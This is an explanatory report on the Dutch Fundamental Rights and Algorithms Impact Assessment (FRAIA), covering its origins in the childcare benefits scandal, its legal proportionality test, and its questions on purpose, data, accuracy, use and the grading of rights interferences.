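# The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA): structure, method and use

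## Why the FRAIA was written and the legal test behind it

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), known in Dutch as *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA), is a questionnaire that helps a Dutch public body decide whether to use an algorithm, and on what conditions. It defines "algorithm" broadly, to include both a fixed rule that checks whether someone has paid a parking fine and a large language model. Fundamental rights are those that a constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial.

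The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned the FRAIA from Utrecht University. Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law, wrote version 1 in 2021 with Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis of the university's Data School, which researches and teaches the impact of technology. The ministry's English translation, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), appeared in March of the following year. Gerards, Muis and Vankan wrote version 2 with Julia Straatman and Max Boiten, and the government announced it on 17 February 2026 in Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). The new version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), streamlined the questions after feedback from users and aligned them with the EU AI Act, whose Article 27 requires a rights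 assessment for certain high-risk systems.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In an interview, the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Data School as ethical guide for the digital government* (2022), Muis explained the origin of the FRAIA using the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*). The tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. A risk model that helped select families for checks included the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In 2020 the ministry issued a general request for an AI impact assessment, and the four authors won the commission with a joint proposal.

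Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible* links the tool to the same affair and the investigations that followed. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authorities had violated people's privacy. In October 2021, Amnesty International agreed and added that the discriminatory algorithms violated human rights. It complained that officials still did not have to identify such risks in advance, and wanted a binding human rights test before a system is designed and while it is in use.

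Dutch bodies already had an instrument for privacy, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law requires for risky processing of personal data. But a DPIA covers little else. Janssen (2021) argued in a note to the Dutch Senate, *Noodzakelijke informatie om risico's, baten en effectiviteit van AI-systemen te beoordelen*, that attention had long gone to privacy while court rulings and research showed pressure on other rights too: the ban on discrimination, free expression, the right to vote and the right to a fair trial. Gerards takes a similar view in *The fundamental rights challenges of algorithms*, noting that algorithms help to detect diseases and control crime, but that they and their applications can easily interfere with fundamental rights.

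Much of the damage in the benefits scandal came from what officials did after they had singled out a family. In *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, the companion guide to version 2, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) therefore tell teams to examine the whole process around an algorithm, including the decisions that staff base on it and any problems that predate it.

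### A discussion that leaves a record

The FRAIA is designed as a conversation between specialists, since a lawyer may not know how often a model errs and a data scientist may not know what the statute permits. "IT, data managers, lawyers, really everyone involved needs to be at the table," Muis said in a remark that Utrecht University reprinted. Version 2 requires at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, and recommends a group of four to seven who meet in person.

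In version 2, Gerards and colleagues suggest having a discussion leader with no stake in the case. They also suggest that one participant type each answer on a shared screen so the whole group can approve it before moving on. At least two people should understand the technology well enough to question it, since otherwise the team depends on one person's word.

In both versions, the team writes down its answers and the considerations and choices behind them. A version 2 assessment ends in written advice on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. A responsible official or politician then decides, and must also accept or reject the residual risk, the harm that may still occur after all planned safeguards are in place.

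Muis (2024), in *FRAIA*, a presentation for the Council of Europe, listed three intended results: an informed decision, documentation of how the organisation reached it, and greater awareness of the ethical side of algorithms. In its announcement, the university also hoped that the tool can help to prevent another benefits scandal. Such an effect on outcomes is much harder to establish than an improvement in the quality of a decision.

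### The Convention's test for limiting a right

Most fundamental rights can be limited. The first paragraph of Article 8 of the ECHR, for instance, protects private life, and the second sets out when a public authority may interfere with it. An interference is any effect that limits the exercise of a right, whether or not it is justified. The European Court of Human Rights has developed the conditions for justification case by case, and lawyers commonly group them into five requirements.

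An algorithm that Gerards and colleagues discuss can illustrate all of them. It uses data about people's sexual behaviour to predict whether their blood might carry an infection such as HIV, and so whether they may become donors.

**Legal basis.** The law must permit the interference in terms clear enough for people to foresee what an authority may do to them, and it must guard against arbitrary use of the power. A would-be donor should be able to find out from the law that the blood service may collect such intimate data and turn people away because of it. Under version 2, a public body may not use an algorithm that affects fundamental rights unless there is a concrete, clearly worded legal basis. For some rights in the Dutch constitution, that basis must be an act of parliament, while for other rights a lower regulation can be enough.

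The FRAIA asks whether there is a legal basis for the task or process in which the algorithm operates. A law might instruct the blood service to keep donated blood safe without mentioning predictions about donors' health based on their sex lives. A team could then confidently answer yes, but the European Court of Human Rights might still find that the law did not make such predictions foreseeable.

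**Legitimate aim.** The interference must serve a purpose the Convention recognises. Article 8 lists several, including national security, the prevention of crime and the protection of health. Protecting patients from infected blood qualifies. This requirement rarely decides a case, but a vague aim makes the rest of the analysis unreliable, because nobody can tell whether an algorithm achieves "safety" in general.

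**Suitability** means that the algorithm must be likely to achieve its stated objective. If the objective is safer donated blood, there must be evidence that the predictions make it safer. This depends partly on error rates, because a model that rejects many healthy donors and passes infected ones does harm without the benefit meant to justify it.

**Necessity.** The authority should ask whether other means, or added safeguards, would achieve the objective with less harm to rights. Lawyers also call this subsidiarity. A questionnaire about sexual behaviour probably intrudes on privacy about as much as the algorithm does, so neither is preferable on rights grounds. Gerards and colleagues would prefer a reliable laboratory test to either, even at a somewhat higher cost. But if the available tests miss certain infections, a questionnaire or an algorithm may be the only way to contain the remaining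 danger to public health.

Officials who follow the FRAIA must routinely consider alternatives, which the Strasbourg Court has done less consistently. According to Strasbourg Observers (2018), the Court only occasionally asked whether a less restrictive means was available until 2012, when its Grand Chamber endorsed some version of that test in general terms in two judgments, *Mouvement Raëlien Suisse v. Switzerland* and *Nada v. Switzerland*.

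An algorithm that meets every earlier requirement must still strike a **fair balance**, which means that its objective must be important enough to justify the harm to rights that remains. For the blood service, this involves weighing the safety of patients against the exclusion of people who want to give blood and the intimate disclosures required of every applicant.

This sequence fits privacy, religion, expression and assembly best, because the Convention articles on those rights state the conditions for limiting them. Equal treatment works somewhat differently. According to version 1, equal treatment legislation gives an exhaustive list of permitted exceptions for direct discrimination, while indirect discrimination requires a broader justification that roughly follows the steps above. Using one sequence for all rights is therefore a simplification, though a useful one for a mixed team.

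A few rights are absolute. No objective can justify torture, inhuman or degrading treatment, or slavery, so there is nothing to balance. Both versions of the FRAIA include the warning that fundamental rights are "seldom" absolute, but they list the ban on torture in the same table as rights that a government may limit, such as freedom of contract. The team's lawyer therefore has to take any absolute right out of the exercise before the weighing starts.

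### Separate questions, and how far they stay separate

Gerards's 2013 article "How to Improve the Necessity Test of the European Court of Human Rights", in the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, discusses how the Court tends to combine suitability, necessity and balancing in one overall judgment of proportionality. The FRAIA separates them. Version 1 makes each a separate step in its seven-step fundamental-rights roadmap. Version 2 keeps suitability and necessity as separate subsections of Part 4 and moves balancing to the final part, Part 5, where the team also weighs costs, efficiency and environmental effects. Both versions cover the legal basis in Part 1, well before the team considers the rights themselves.

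The separation is incomplete in version 2, because some balancing already happens in the suitability and necessity questions. At the end of each set, the team must decide whether using the algorithm is reasonable given the seriousness of the interference. Still, a reader of the completed record can see whether a plan failed because it would not work or because a less intrusive option was available, which an overall verdict of "disproportionate" would not show.

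Gerards' later work gives the final balancing a smaller role. In *Moving Away from Open Judicial Balancing Review*, Gerards (2023) predicted that in Covid-19 cases the Strasbourg Court would rely much less on open balancing than on analogies with earlier cases and on procedural review, in which judges look at how carefully an authority reached its decision. Version 2 follows a somewhat similar order. The team first applies any concrete criteria in legislation or case law, and takes up the open questions about seriousness, suitability and necessity only if those criteria leave the matter unsettled.

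### Core and periphery

The notes to version 1 give the sources for the rest of the method. The three grades of interference are loosely based on Gerards' 2002 study of how courts review equal treatment cases (in English in 2005 as *Judicial Review in Equal Treatment Cases*), her 2018 paper on core rights, and Heleen Janssen's 2020 method for assessing automated decision-making. Janssen's article is also the source of several safeguards in an annex, such as trial runs with limited data and legal powers that expire unless renewed. *Algoritmes en grondrechten* (2018), by Max Vetzo, Gerards and Remco Nehmelman, is the source for the grouping of rights into clusters. For the link between grave harm and strong reasons, the notes refer to the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The bibliography also includes Gerards' *General Principles of the European Convention on Human Rights*, a 2019 book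 on how the Strasbourg Court approaches its cases.

The legal test relies mainly on two ideas. The first is that a right has a core and a periphery. Legal texts state rights broadly, so "privacy" covers matters from gender identity to camera surveillance in a shopping street. Gerards and colleagues locate the core of a right in the reason for recognising it as fundamental. For privacy, that reason is personal autonomy and human dignity. Sexual identity and bodily integrity are close to this core, while choosing one's own cycle route to work or letting a dog off the lead in the park is far from it. The core of free expression is democracy and pluralism, so political speech and a free press are near the centre and advertising is near the edge. For procedural rights, access to a court is central and a rule about how to submit an appeal is peripheral.

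Long before the FRAIA, Gerards used a related distinction in *The Prism of Fundamental Rights* (2012), which proposed that the Strasbourg Court defer more to national courts when a case concerns individual interests rather than fundamental rights.

The team must estimate how far the algorithm restricts the part of the right in question, as well as how close that part is to the core. An app that nudges cyclists towards quieter streets affects a minor aspect of autonomy, and a cyclist can ignore it, whereas the blood donor algorithm excludes some people altogether. Gerards and colleagues suggest that being able to give blood is of medium importance. But the algorithm may exclude people because of their sexual behaviour or identity, and described that way, it affects the core of privacy. The rating therefore depends on how the team describes the right, and Gerards and colleagues accept that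 no objective answer exists. They want team members to debate the question and reach a shared view.

### Graver interference, stronger justification

The second idea is that a more serious interference with a right needs stronger reasons. The best-known version is in Alexy's *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*: the more an act damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He added that a more serious interference also requires greater certainty about the facts used to justify it.

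Both rules have a counterpart in the FRAIA. A serious interference requires a weighty objective. It also requires better evidence that the algorithm works and a more thorough search for alternatives. For the cycling app, Gerards and colleagues accept a wide margin of uncertainty, because little is lost if the nudges have no effect. The blood donor algorithm calls for thorough research beforehand, as does any system that distinguishes between people on a protected ground such as sex or religion. Gerards and colleagues see virtually no possible justification for risk profiling by race.

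This helps a public body with dozens of algorithms focus its effort where people stand to lose most. It also makes the assessment depend heavily on the early judgment of how serious the harm is. A team that underrates the harm will ask for less evidence at each later step and may never find the facts that would have corrected its judgment.

### A judge's test in the hands of officials

A judge at the European Court of Human Rights assesses something that has already happened to a particular person. Officials complete a FRAIA before deployment, usually for an algorithm that will affect thousands of people they will never meet, so they can only forecast whether it will work. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the acceptable margin of uncertainty as part of the question.

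Officials can also redesign the system, which a court cannot do even when it finds a violation. A project team can drop a variable, add a human check or choose another instrument altogether, and then go through the questions again. The best argument for applying the test earlier is that changes are easiest to make before anyone has suffered harm.

A FRAIA assessment is less independent than a court's, because the people who want the algorithm help to judge it. In court, an applicant argues against the government before judges who have no interest in the project. For the fundamental-rights roadmap, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations lists a project leader, domain expert and legal adviser in version 1, but nobody to speak for those whom the algorithm will affect. Version 2 gives the option of involving interest groups or citizens' representatives, either in the discussion itself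 or through separate consultation.

The sliding scale also changes meaning. In Gerards' work on judicial review, it determines how closely a court checks a decision that someone else has made. Light review by the court does not excuse the authority from investigating the matter properly. In version 1, the scale determines how thorough the authority's own investigation must be, and for a less serious interference the instruction reads "no special due diligence required". Courts show restraint partly because they assume the authority has already investigated properly. When the authority applies the same restraint to its own plan, there may have been no proper investigation at all.

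## What the FRAIA asks about purpose, data, design and use

Before a team weighs any harm to rights, it has to describe what it wants to build and how staff will use it. In version 2, Gerards and colleagues divide this work into three parts, "Why?", "What?" and "How?", which contain 52 of the 68 numbered questions. The same three parts contain 50 of the 57 questions in version 1. When a team cannot answer a question in version 2, it records an action point and names someone to follow it up.

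### Part 1: why use an algorithm

Version 2 first asks what problem prompted the project and what the algorithm should achieve. The team separates the main objective from secondary ones, which the algorithm has less need to achieve in full.

Both versions use the same contrast to show how precise an objective should be. "Protection of national security" is too vague on its own, so in version 1 the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations suggests adding a specific aim, such as automatically charting and analysing "indicators for terrorism risks at specific locations". Its other example is using text analysis to reduce workload so that the organisation needs four fewer full-time staff in the new year.

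The staffing example is the better model because anyone can check a year later whether the four posts are gone. The terrorism objective is specific, but it describes an activity rather than a result, so a system that charted useless indicators would still meet it. Part 3 of version 2 partly addresses this weakness by asking when the team will consider the algorithm a success, and on what evidence.

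Version 1 also asks at the outset why the problem requires an algorithm, and suggests comparing it with a non-digital process. Part 1 of version 2 omits this question. The team considers alternatives when it chooses a type of algorithm, but it isn't asked directly whether it could manage without one until Part 4, and it can skip that question if existing law already settles the rights issue. The closing part asks how necessary the algorithm is, but by then the team has spent hours on the design and may be reluctant to give it up.

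The team then lists up to six public values that the algorithm may promote and up to six that it may harm. Version 1 gives equality, solidarity, security and efficient use of resources as examples, and asks the team to rank the values behind the project if it can. Part 3 of Version 2 refers back to these lists but swaps them, so the question about risks points to the values the algorithm may promote and the question about benefits points to those it may harm.

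Three answers in Part 1 should stop the project, at least until the team has fixed the problem.

Version 2 asks whether Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits the system. In the guide, Gerards and colleagues mention harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or social situation, and social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate disadvantage. If the system is prohibited, the team can end the questionnaire there. Version 1 predates the Act and has no such check.

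Versions 1 and 2 of the FRAIA both rule out an algorithm that lacks a required legal basis. Version 1 is stricter because it requires the law to clearly allow the use of an algorithm, not just the task it serves, and to make that use foreseeable.

In Version 2, algorithms that serve purely internal processes are exempt from the legal check. The questionnaire states this exemption without further conditions, while the guide limits it to algorithms with no direct impact on people. A team that reads only the questionnaire could therefore wrongly skip the check for software that ranks staff for dismissal, which is arguably internal but plainly affects employees.

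The team records who is responsible for developing, using and maintaining the algorithm, and who has final responsibility. If the team cannot secure these responsibilities, both versions of the FRAIA forbid using the algorithm. Gerards and colleagues also want the arrangement to survive reorganisations and staff changes.

Version 2 gives the exit strategy its own question, whereas version 1 treats it as a point to consider under responsibilities. A broad outline of the strategy is enough. It is meant to prevent an organisation from continuing with an inaccurate system because it has invested so much that stopping seems impossible.

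For most questions, version 1 specifies who should answer. For example, a legal adviser and the commissioning client deal with the legal basis, while a citizen panel or interest group may help to define the objectives. The version 2 guide instead uses a single table to rate each role as essential, desirable or optional for each part. The table makes planning easier, but it doesn't show whose knowledge each question requires.

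### Part 2: data and design

Part 2 needs the data scientist most, along with the developer if the organisation bought the system. The team first states what type of algorithm it has in mind. If nobody has even a rough idea yet, Gerards and colleagues advise pausing the assessment until someone does.

Many systems combine several algorithms. For instance, a fraud detection tool may use indicators that other algorithms calculate. Version 2 tells the team to complete Part 2 separately for each algorithm, starting with the last in the chain because it is closest to the policy objective. The other parts cover the system as a whole.

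Version 2 then has separate questions for hand-written rules and learned models, which differ in who or what determines the rule. If an expert decides that more than three errors in a year's paperwork should trigger a fraud check, the rule is hand-written, even if the expert based it on statistics. A learned model is one where a computer works out from past cases which characteristics go with fraud.

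If the algorithm uses hand-written rules, the team explains how people arrived at them and what assumptions and bias they contain. If it uses a learned model, the team identifies the training and test data, judges their quality, and considers whether they represent the setting in which the algorithm will operate. The test data must be separate from the training data to show how the model handles new cases. In both cases, the team must also justify how much data it uses, because extra data may improve performance only slightly while making the result harder to explain, and EU privacy law forbids using more personal data than necessary.

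Bias can enter through a measure that looks reasonable. Gerards and colleagues give the example of an organisation that estimates the risk of incapacity for work from past interruptions in employment. Women would score higher, partly because they take longer leave when they have children. Data collection can also cause bias. An online survey mostly reaches people with enough digital skills to complete it, so a system that relies on the survey may serve everyone else badly.

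A model can also learn the wrong features from balanced training data. Both versions describe a network that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, because one animal usually appeared in snow and the other on grass, though the versions differ on which. Testing the network on similar photographs would not have revealed the problem, because it would still have scored well.

Version 1 asks more than version 2 about addressing bias. It asks how the team will correct for bias in the data, what measures could prevent the algorithm from amplifying it, and whether the assumptions behind the choice and weighting of indicators are valid. Part 2 of version 2 mainly asks the team to identify bias and leaves most of the remedies to later parts.

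Neither version has a numbered question that asks for error rates by group, although these would show most directly whether a system works worse for some people than for others. Dutch organisations can now also use NTA 8047, a technical agreement announced by Digital Government in July 2026, which gives practical steps for managing bias and discrimination in profiling algorithms.

The remaining questions concern security and suppliers. The team checks how input and output data are protected and who has access to each. Version 1 also covers access logs and compliance with archiving rules. If an outside company built the algorithm, the public body needs clear agreements on ownership, management and updates, and must still be able to explain how the system works. For AI systems under the EU AI Act, it should also obtain the supplier's instructions. If it uses the system outside the context described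 in those instructions, it takes over the developer's duty to show that the system works well enough.

### Accuracy and the parking ticket

Version 1 explains accuracy using the example of an algorithm that checks whether people have paid their parking tickets in full. The algorithm compares the payment reference and amount with the outstanding ticket. A "positive" means that the algorithm classifies the ticket as paid, so the four possible outcomes are true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

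The invented figures below show two programs that each check 10,000 tickets, of which 9,900 are paid and 100 are not.

| Outcome | Actual status | Algorithm's result | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| True positive | Paid | Paid | 9,900 | 9,810 |
| False negative | Paid | Not paid | 0 | 90 |
| False positive | Not paid | Paid | 100 | 10 |
| True negative | Not paid | Not paid | 0 | 90 |

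Both programs are right about 9,900 of the 10,000 tickets, so both are 99% accurate. Program A marks every ticket as paid. It never marks a paid ticket as unpaid, but it also misses every unpaid ticket, so it is useless. Program B finds 90 of the 100 unpaid tickets, but it also marks 90 paid tickets as unpaid. If the authority sends a demand for each of the 180 tickets that Program B marks as unpaid, half of those demands will be wrong.

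The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations explains that such false negatives could arise when people type the payment reference in the comments box, because the algorithm checks only the designated field. The team then has to decide whether to change the algorithm or accept the errors. A mistaken payment reminder is a nuisance that a phone call might resolve, but an automatic surcharge would be much worse.

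Version 1 warns about 99% accuracy with a different example, a test for a fatal disease. A false negative means a dying patient is sent home, and high overall accuracy means little if many people die as a result. Version 2 repeats the warning and the payment example, now with a traffic fine. Its table swaps the labels for false positives and false negatives, but the list directly below labels them correctly.

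For algorithms that produce a number instead of a yes or no, the version 2 guide recommends comparing the effects of estimates that are too high and too low. If a municipality bases its social support budget on an underestimate of demand, people who badly need help may not get it, while an overestimate mostly ties up money.

The three accuracy questions in version 2 cover which measure to use, what score is good enough, and what would happen to people if the algorithm made a mistake. Unlike version 1, they do not explicitly ask what score the algorithm achieved, although the guide assumes that the team has looked at the results. Neither version sets a minimum score. Gerards and colleagues call the required standard a subjective matter that needs careful thought, which is reasonable for a tool that applies to algorithms dealing with both parking tickets and disease. But without a minimum,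 a team can choose a standard that its algorithm already meets.

Teams have good reason to settle this before deployment, because many errors are hard to see afterwards. An official who receives only the files that an algorithm has selected cannot know which other files needed attention. Monitoring would not reveal these errors unless someone also checked a sample of the files the algorithm did not select.

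### Part 3: how staff will use the output

In both versions, Part 3 assumes that an algorithm has no undesired effects in itself, and that harm always comes from how an organisation uses it, the context, and the decisions the organisation attaches to the output.

The premise leads assessors to look at things that a technical test would miss. Gerards and colleagues describe scan cars, which photograph number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. The cars could not recognise a disabled parking card behind a windscreen, so drivers with a card had to register their number plates in a separate database. Each municipality has its own database and rules. People who drive to several towns, or whose child has several carers, now have to do paperwork that they didn't need to do before.

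The premise is too strong as a claim about causes and works better as a reminder that a good model is not enough. A biased score harms nobody if nobody acts on it, but if two models feed the same process and one wrongly flags more women, the difference in harm comes from the model. The scan cars had a technical fault as well as an organisational one, since better recognition would have made the database unnecessary. Some interference with rights also happens before a model produces any output, for instance when an organisation collects sensitive personal data to train it. Part 2's questions about bias and data minimisation would make little sense if design didn't matter too.

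Version 2 of the FRAIA asks the team to describe the whole process, what happens to the algorithm's output and which decisions follow from it. The team also records when, where and how often the algorithm will run, and any side effects on other processes.

The next questions are about whether staff can depart from the algorithm's result and know enough to judge when to do so. Gerards and colleagues warn that giving a human a symbolic role in the process is not enough. According to Version 1, the role can easily become symbolic because people tend to regard a computer's decision as neutral and believe it more readily (automation bias), and they give too much weight to the first information they receive (anchoring). A written right to overrule the system is therefore weak evidence of human control. Once the system is running, figures on how often staff overrule it would be more useful.

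Version 2 adds a question about whether the algorithm threatens employees' existing skills. For example, a lawyer who lets software find every relevant passage may save time but get less practice in research. This could eventually weaken human oversight, because staff who no longer do the work may struggle to spot a bad result.

The team decides what to communicate to colleagues and the public, and who is responsible for doing so. It also considers how understandable the algorithm is to the people it affects. Gerards and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum and accept that an organisation may choose to disclose nothing if it can justify this. They distinguish technical transparency, which serves experts such as regulators, from an explanation that ordinary people can follow. They suggest separate strategies for the two because one document rarely does both well.

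The monitoring questions cover the whole life of the algorithm. Version 2 asks whether staff and affected people can easily report a problem, and what happens to their reports. Members of the public can use formal objections, appeals and complaints, but these routes seldom suit employees, who may well be the first to notice a problem. Version 1 has no separate question about reports from staff, but it does ask what consequences auditors and regulators can attach to the use of an algorithm. Version 2 drops that question.

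The team must also consider function creep, the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond its original purpose. In the guide's example, an office installs a check-in system for security and later uses it to see which employees arrive late. The earlier assessment does not cover this new use, because the team weighed the risks against a different purpose.

Part 3 ends with the effects on people and society. The team identifies the groups that the algorithm may affect, the risks and benefits for each, whether those people have a say, and whether they can opt out. Gerards and colleagues ask for particular attention to historically vulnerable groups and to people who belong to more than one. For example, if facial recognition works worse on dark skin and worse on women, dark-skinned women face both disadvantages.

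The final set of questions covers effects beyond the individual system. One government chatbot may make little difference, but replacing human staff with chatbots everywhere could make the government less accessible and change its relationship with citizens. A single project team can raise this concern but has little power to resolve it, because other organisations decide for themselves whether to use chatbots.

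Unlike Part 1, Part 3 has no answers that automatically stop a project. A team can write that affected people have no say and cannot opt out, and then move on. Those answers matter only if the team gives them weight when it considers rights and writes its advice.

### Generative and general-purpose AI

Version 2 covers generative AI, which produces text, images or video, but Gerards and colleagues warn that such systems can be difficult to assess. A public body almost always uses a model that an outside supplier has already trained, and usually cannot find out what data the model was trained on, how it was trained or what bias it contains. The public body may therefore be unable to give useful answers to the questions about data sources, quality and representativeness.

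General-purpose AI is difficult to assess even earlier, in Part 1, because it can serve many different purposes. A chatbot might summarise letters in one department and answer questions about benefits in another. Without a definite objective, the team cannot judge whether the chatbot is effective or whom it might harm.

In the guide, Gerards and colleagues recommend defining concrete uses for the model, each with its own objective, and considering how to keep staff from using it for anything else. They advise requesting the supplier's documentation and, if possible, inviting the supplier to the Part 2 discussion.

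They also recommend assuming that the model is biased and examining its output rather than the model itself. For example, an image generator may show nurses as women and builders as men. For a chatbot, the team can rate answers as right or wrong, or as helpful or unhelpful, and then consider the consequences of each kind of error.

This is a sensible way round missing information, but it makes the assessment depend much more on testing, and the FRAIA does not specify how many outputs to test or for which groups. A supplier can also update its model after the assessment. The guide includes the impact of updates under ownership. This matters especially for generative AI, because the tested outputs are the team's main evidence.

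### Sessions and length

For version 2, Gerards and colleagues recommend that the group of four to seven people spread the work over several meetings. The first two-hour meeting covers Parts 1 and 2, and the second covers Part 3 and a brainstorm about the rights at stake. A lawyer then researches the applicable legislation and case law, and the group meets for a final hour to finish Part 4 and the closing part. As alternatives, the guide suggests two three-hour sessions or three two-hour sessions, ideally a week or two apart. The group should do the work while it can still change the design, and well before a delivery deadline.

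The two versions compare as follows.

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Why? | 8 | 9 |
| 2. What? | 23 | 18 |
| 3. How? | 19 | 25 |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 7 | 16 |
| **Total** | **57** | **68** |

Version 2 also has three closing tasks without question numbers. Digital Government described the new version as simplified. It has eleven more questions than version 1, but many teams can skip some of the questions. A team with only hand-written rules omits the four questions about learned models, and a team with only a learned model omits three about rules. Nine of the questions in Part 4 apply only if existing law leaves the rights issue unsettled. The shortest route therefore has 55 questions. Version 2 also moves most of the explanation to a separate guide. In version 1, the explanation appears between the questions, and the document is 99 pages long.

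The recommended schedule is still tight. A team with one learned model has 24 questions to answer in the first two hours, or five minutes each. That may be enough time to record who owns the algorithm, but not to investigate whether the training data represent the population. The quality of the answers will depend heavily on what people find out beforehand. Gerards and colleagues therefore advise teams to gather existing documentation first, and allow them to copy text from it after checking that it is correct and fits the case.

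## How the FRAIA weighs harm to fundamental rights

Once the team has described the algorithm and how staff will use it, Part 4 turns to the people it may harm. In version 1, this part is the fundamental-rights roadmap, which has seven steps:

1. Right affected: which fundamental rights does the algorithm affect or threaten?
2. Specific legislation: does a law already set out how far a public body may limit that right?
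3. Seriousness: how badly does the algorithm harm the right?
4. Objectives: what should the algorithm achieve?
5. Suitability: is it likely to achieve that?
6. Necessity: would another instrument, or an added safeguard, do less harm?
7. Balancing: are the objectives weighty enough to justify the harm that remains?

The steps follow the order of the ECHR test, except that the team has already checked the legal basis in Part 1. The team goes through the steps separately for each right, so one algorithm may need several rounds.

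### Finding the rights at stake

An annex to version 1 sorts rights into four clusters. The cluster of rights relating to the person includes privacy, bodily integrity and data protection, along with social and economic rights such as a minimum income. Freedom rights cover expression, religion, association, protest and voting. The equality cluster contains equality before the law and the bans on discrimination, and the procedural cluster includes the rights to good administration and a fair trial. The annex also describes the values behind each cluster, which the team needs later to judge how serious an interference is.

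The equality table in the English translation contains an error. Next to "reasonable accommodation", which usually means adjustments for people with disabilities, it lists voting rights and the right to petition, apparently copied from the table of freedoms. A team that relies on the table could overlook reasonable accommodation.

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations wants the team to check three kinds of rights for every algorithm. The first is equal treatment, because many algorithms exist to sort people into categories and many data sets reflect past discrimination. The second is data protection, because many systems use personal data. The third is procedural rights and good administration, because people who cannot find out how an algorithm affected a decision will struggle to challenge the decision or prove discrimination.

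Which other rights are affected depends on the policy area. For example, software that detects hate speech probably affects free expression, and a system that helps people find work may affect their autonomy.

### When legislation ends the test

Some laws regulate a right so fully that the team can assess the right by applying the law alone. Version 1 treats the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as one of these. If the GDPR applies, the team assesses data protection under it, usually through a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and skips the remaining steps for that right. The public body may not process the data until the DPIA is complete. If large risks remain, the public body must consult the data protection authority.

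Many other laws cover only part of a right, in which case the team continues with the roadmap. Equal treatment legislation has a fixed list of exceptions for direct discrimination, so the team has nothing to weigh in those cases. Steps 3 to 7 are still relevant to indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion such as language puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

### Red, yellow and green

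In step 3, the team grades the interference as red (serious), yellow (medium) or green (less serious). The grade depends on how close the affected aspect is to the core of the right and how far the algorithm restricts it.

Version 1 illustrates the scale with Covid-19 measures and freedom of movement. The core of that right is the freedom to choose where, how and with whom to go out. A full lockdown enforced by fines is red. A partial lockdown with fines for breaking certain rules, such as a ban on meetings, is yellow, and a duty to notify the authorities of an event is green. Urgent advice to wear a face mask doesn't interfere with the right.

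These measures are fairly easy to rank because they all concern the same freedom and differ mainly in how much they restrict it. It is harder to grade an algorithm that slightly restricts a core aspect of a right or severely restricts a marginal one. Version 1 has no rule for such cases. In version 2, Gerards and colleagues suggest that "medium" will often be the right answer.

The colour then determines how strict the later steps are, with lighter requirements for yellow than for red. For a red interference, a high number of expected errors may be reason enough to abandon the algorithm. If the interference is red or yellow and safeguards cannot remove doubts about necessity, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations sees "very good reason" to consider dropping the plan.

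### Safeguards and a second round

To judge necessity, the team looks for other types of algorithm, other suppliers, and instruments that don't use an algorithm. It also considers safeguards, and a second annex to version 1 lists examples. Some change the system itself, for example by giving training examples different weights to reduce bias, or by using tools that show how much a protected characteristic influences the result. Others change the rules around it. A public body can require regular audits, cap the use of the algorithm, give staff a checklist for decisions based on its output, or let affected citizens take part.

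The list does not rank these measures by strength. It also includes a version of the Hippocratic oath for developers, which would do much less than an audit to uncover a biased selection.

If the team adopts a safeguard, it must go through the roadmap again to check that the harm falls. The second round matters because a safeguard can create a new problem. For instance, a public body may need data on ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, which raises a question about data protection.

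Sometimes an alternative is slightly less effective but also less harmful. Version 1 has no fixed rule for that trade-off and leaves it to open discussion.

### The welfare-fraud example

In version 1, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations includes a fictitious example of an algorithm that predicts social security fraud. The completed form has one row for each of three rights, which the table below shows as columns.

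| Step | Data protection | Indirect discrimination by national origin | Right to an effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific legislation | GDPR, DPIA required | General Equal Treatment Act | General Administrative Law Act |
| Seriousness | See DPIA | Red | Green |
| Objectives | See DPIA | Fighting fraud, good use of public money, efficiency | The same |
| Suitability | See DPIA | Yes | Yes |
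| Necessity | See DPIA | Yes, but only with safeguards | Yes, with extra attention to explanation |
| Balancing | See DPIA | No | Yes |

Data protection leaves the roadmap at once, and the DPIA answers every remaining question.

The discrimination row is red because the algorithm would lead officials to check certain groups for fraud sooner. That can be strongly stigmatising, and national origin is a "suspect" ground, meaning the law allows distinctions based on it only for weighty reasons. The algorithm passes the suitability step, and it passes the necessity step if the public body adds safeguards. It fails the balancing step because, even with those safeguards, the benefits don't outweigh the heavy stigma a protected group would bear.

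The right to a remedy is graded green. People can still challenge a decision, although they may find it harder to know what to contest. The suitability answer in this row is a poor model because it explains that the procedure meets the legal requirements for challenging a decision, when the question was whether the algorithm would help to catch fraud.

This algorithm passed the necessity step but failed at balancing, where a team can reject a system because its harm is too great, even if it works and has no better alternative. Passing on the right to a remedy cannot make up for failing on discrimination, because each interference needs its own justification.

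The example is less helpful on evidence. In the discrimination row, the suitability answer is only "Yes because …", with no reason given. The example shows the order of the steps but not how much proof a red grade requires, which a real team would most need to know.

### What version 2 changed

In version 2, the team brainstorms rights that the algorithm may protect as well as those it may harm. For example, an algorithm that distinguishes carefully between families' needs for social support could strengthen their right to family life while also profiling them. The team then narrows the list to rights the algorithm will realistically affect. As a rule of thumb, Gerards and colleagues suggest the three standard kinds plus one or two others.

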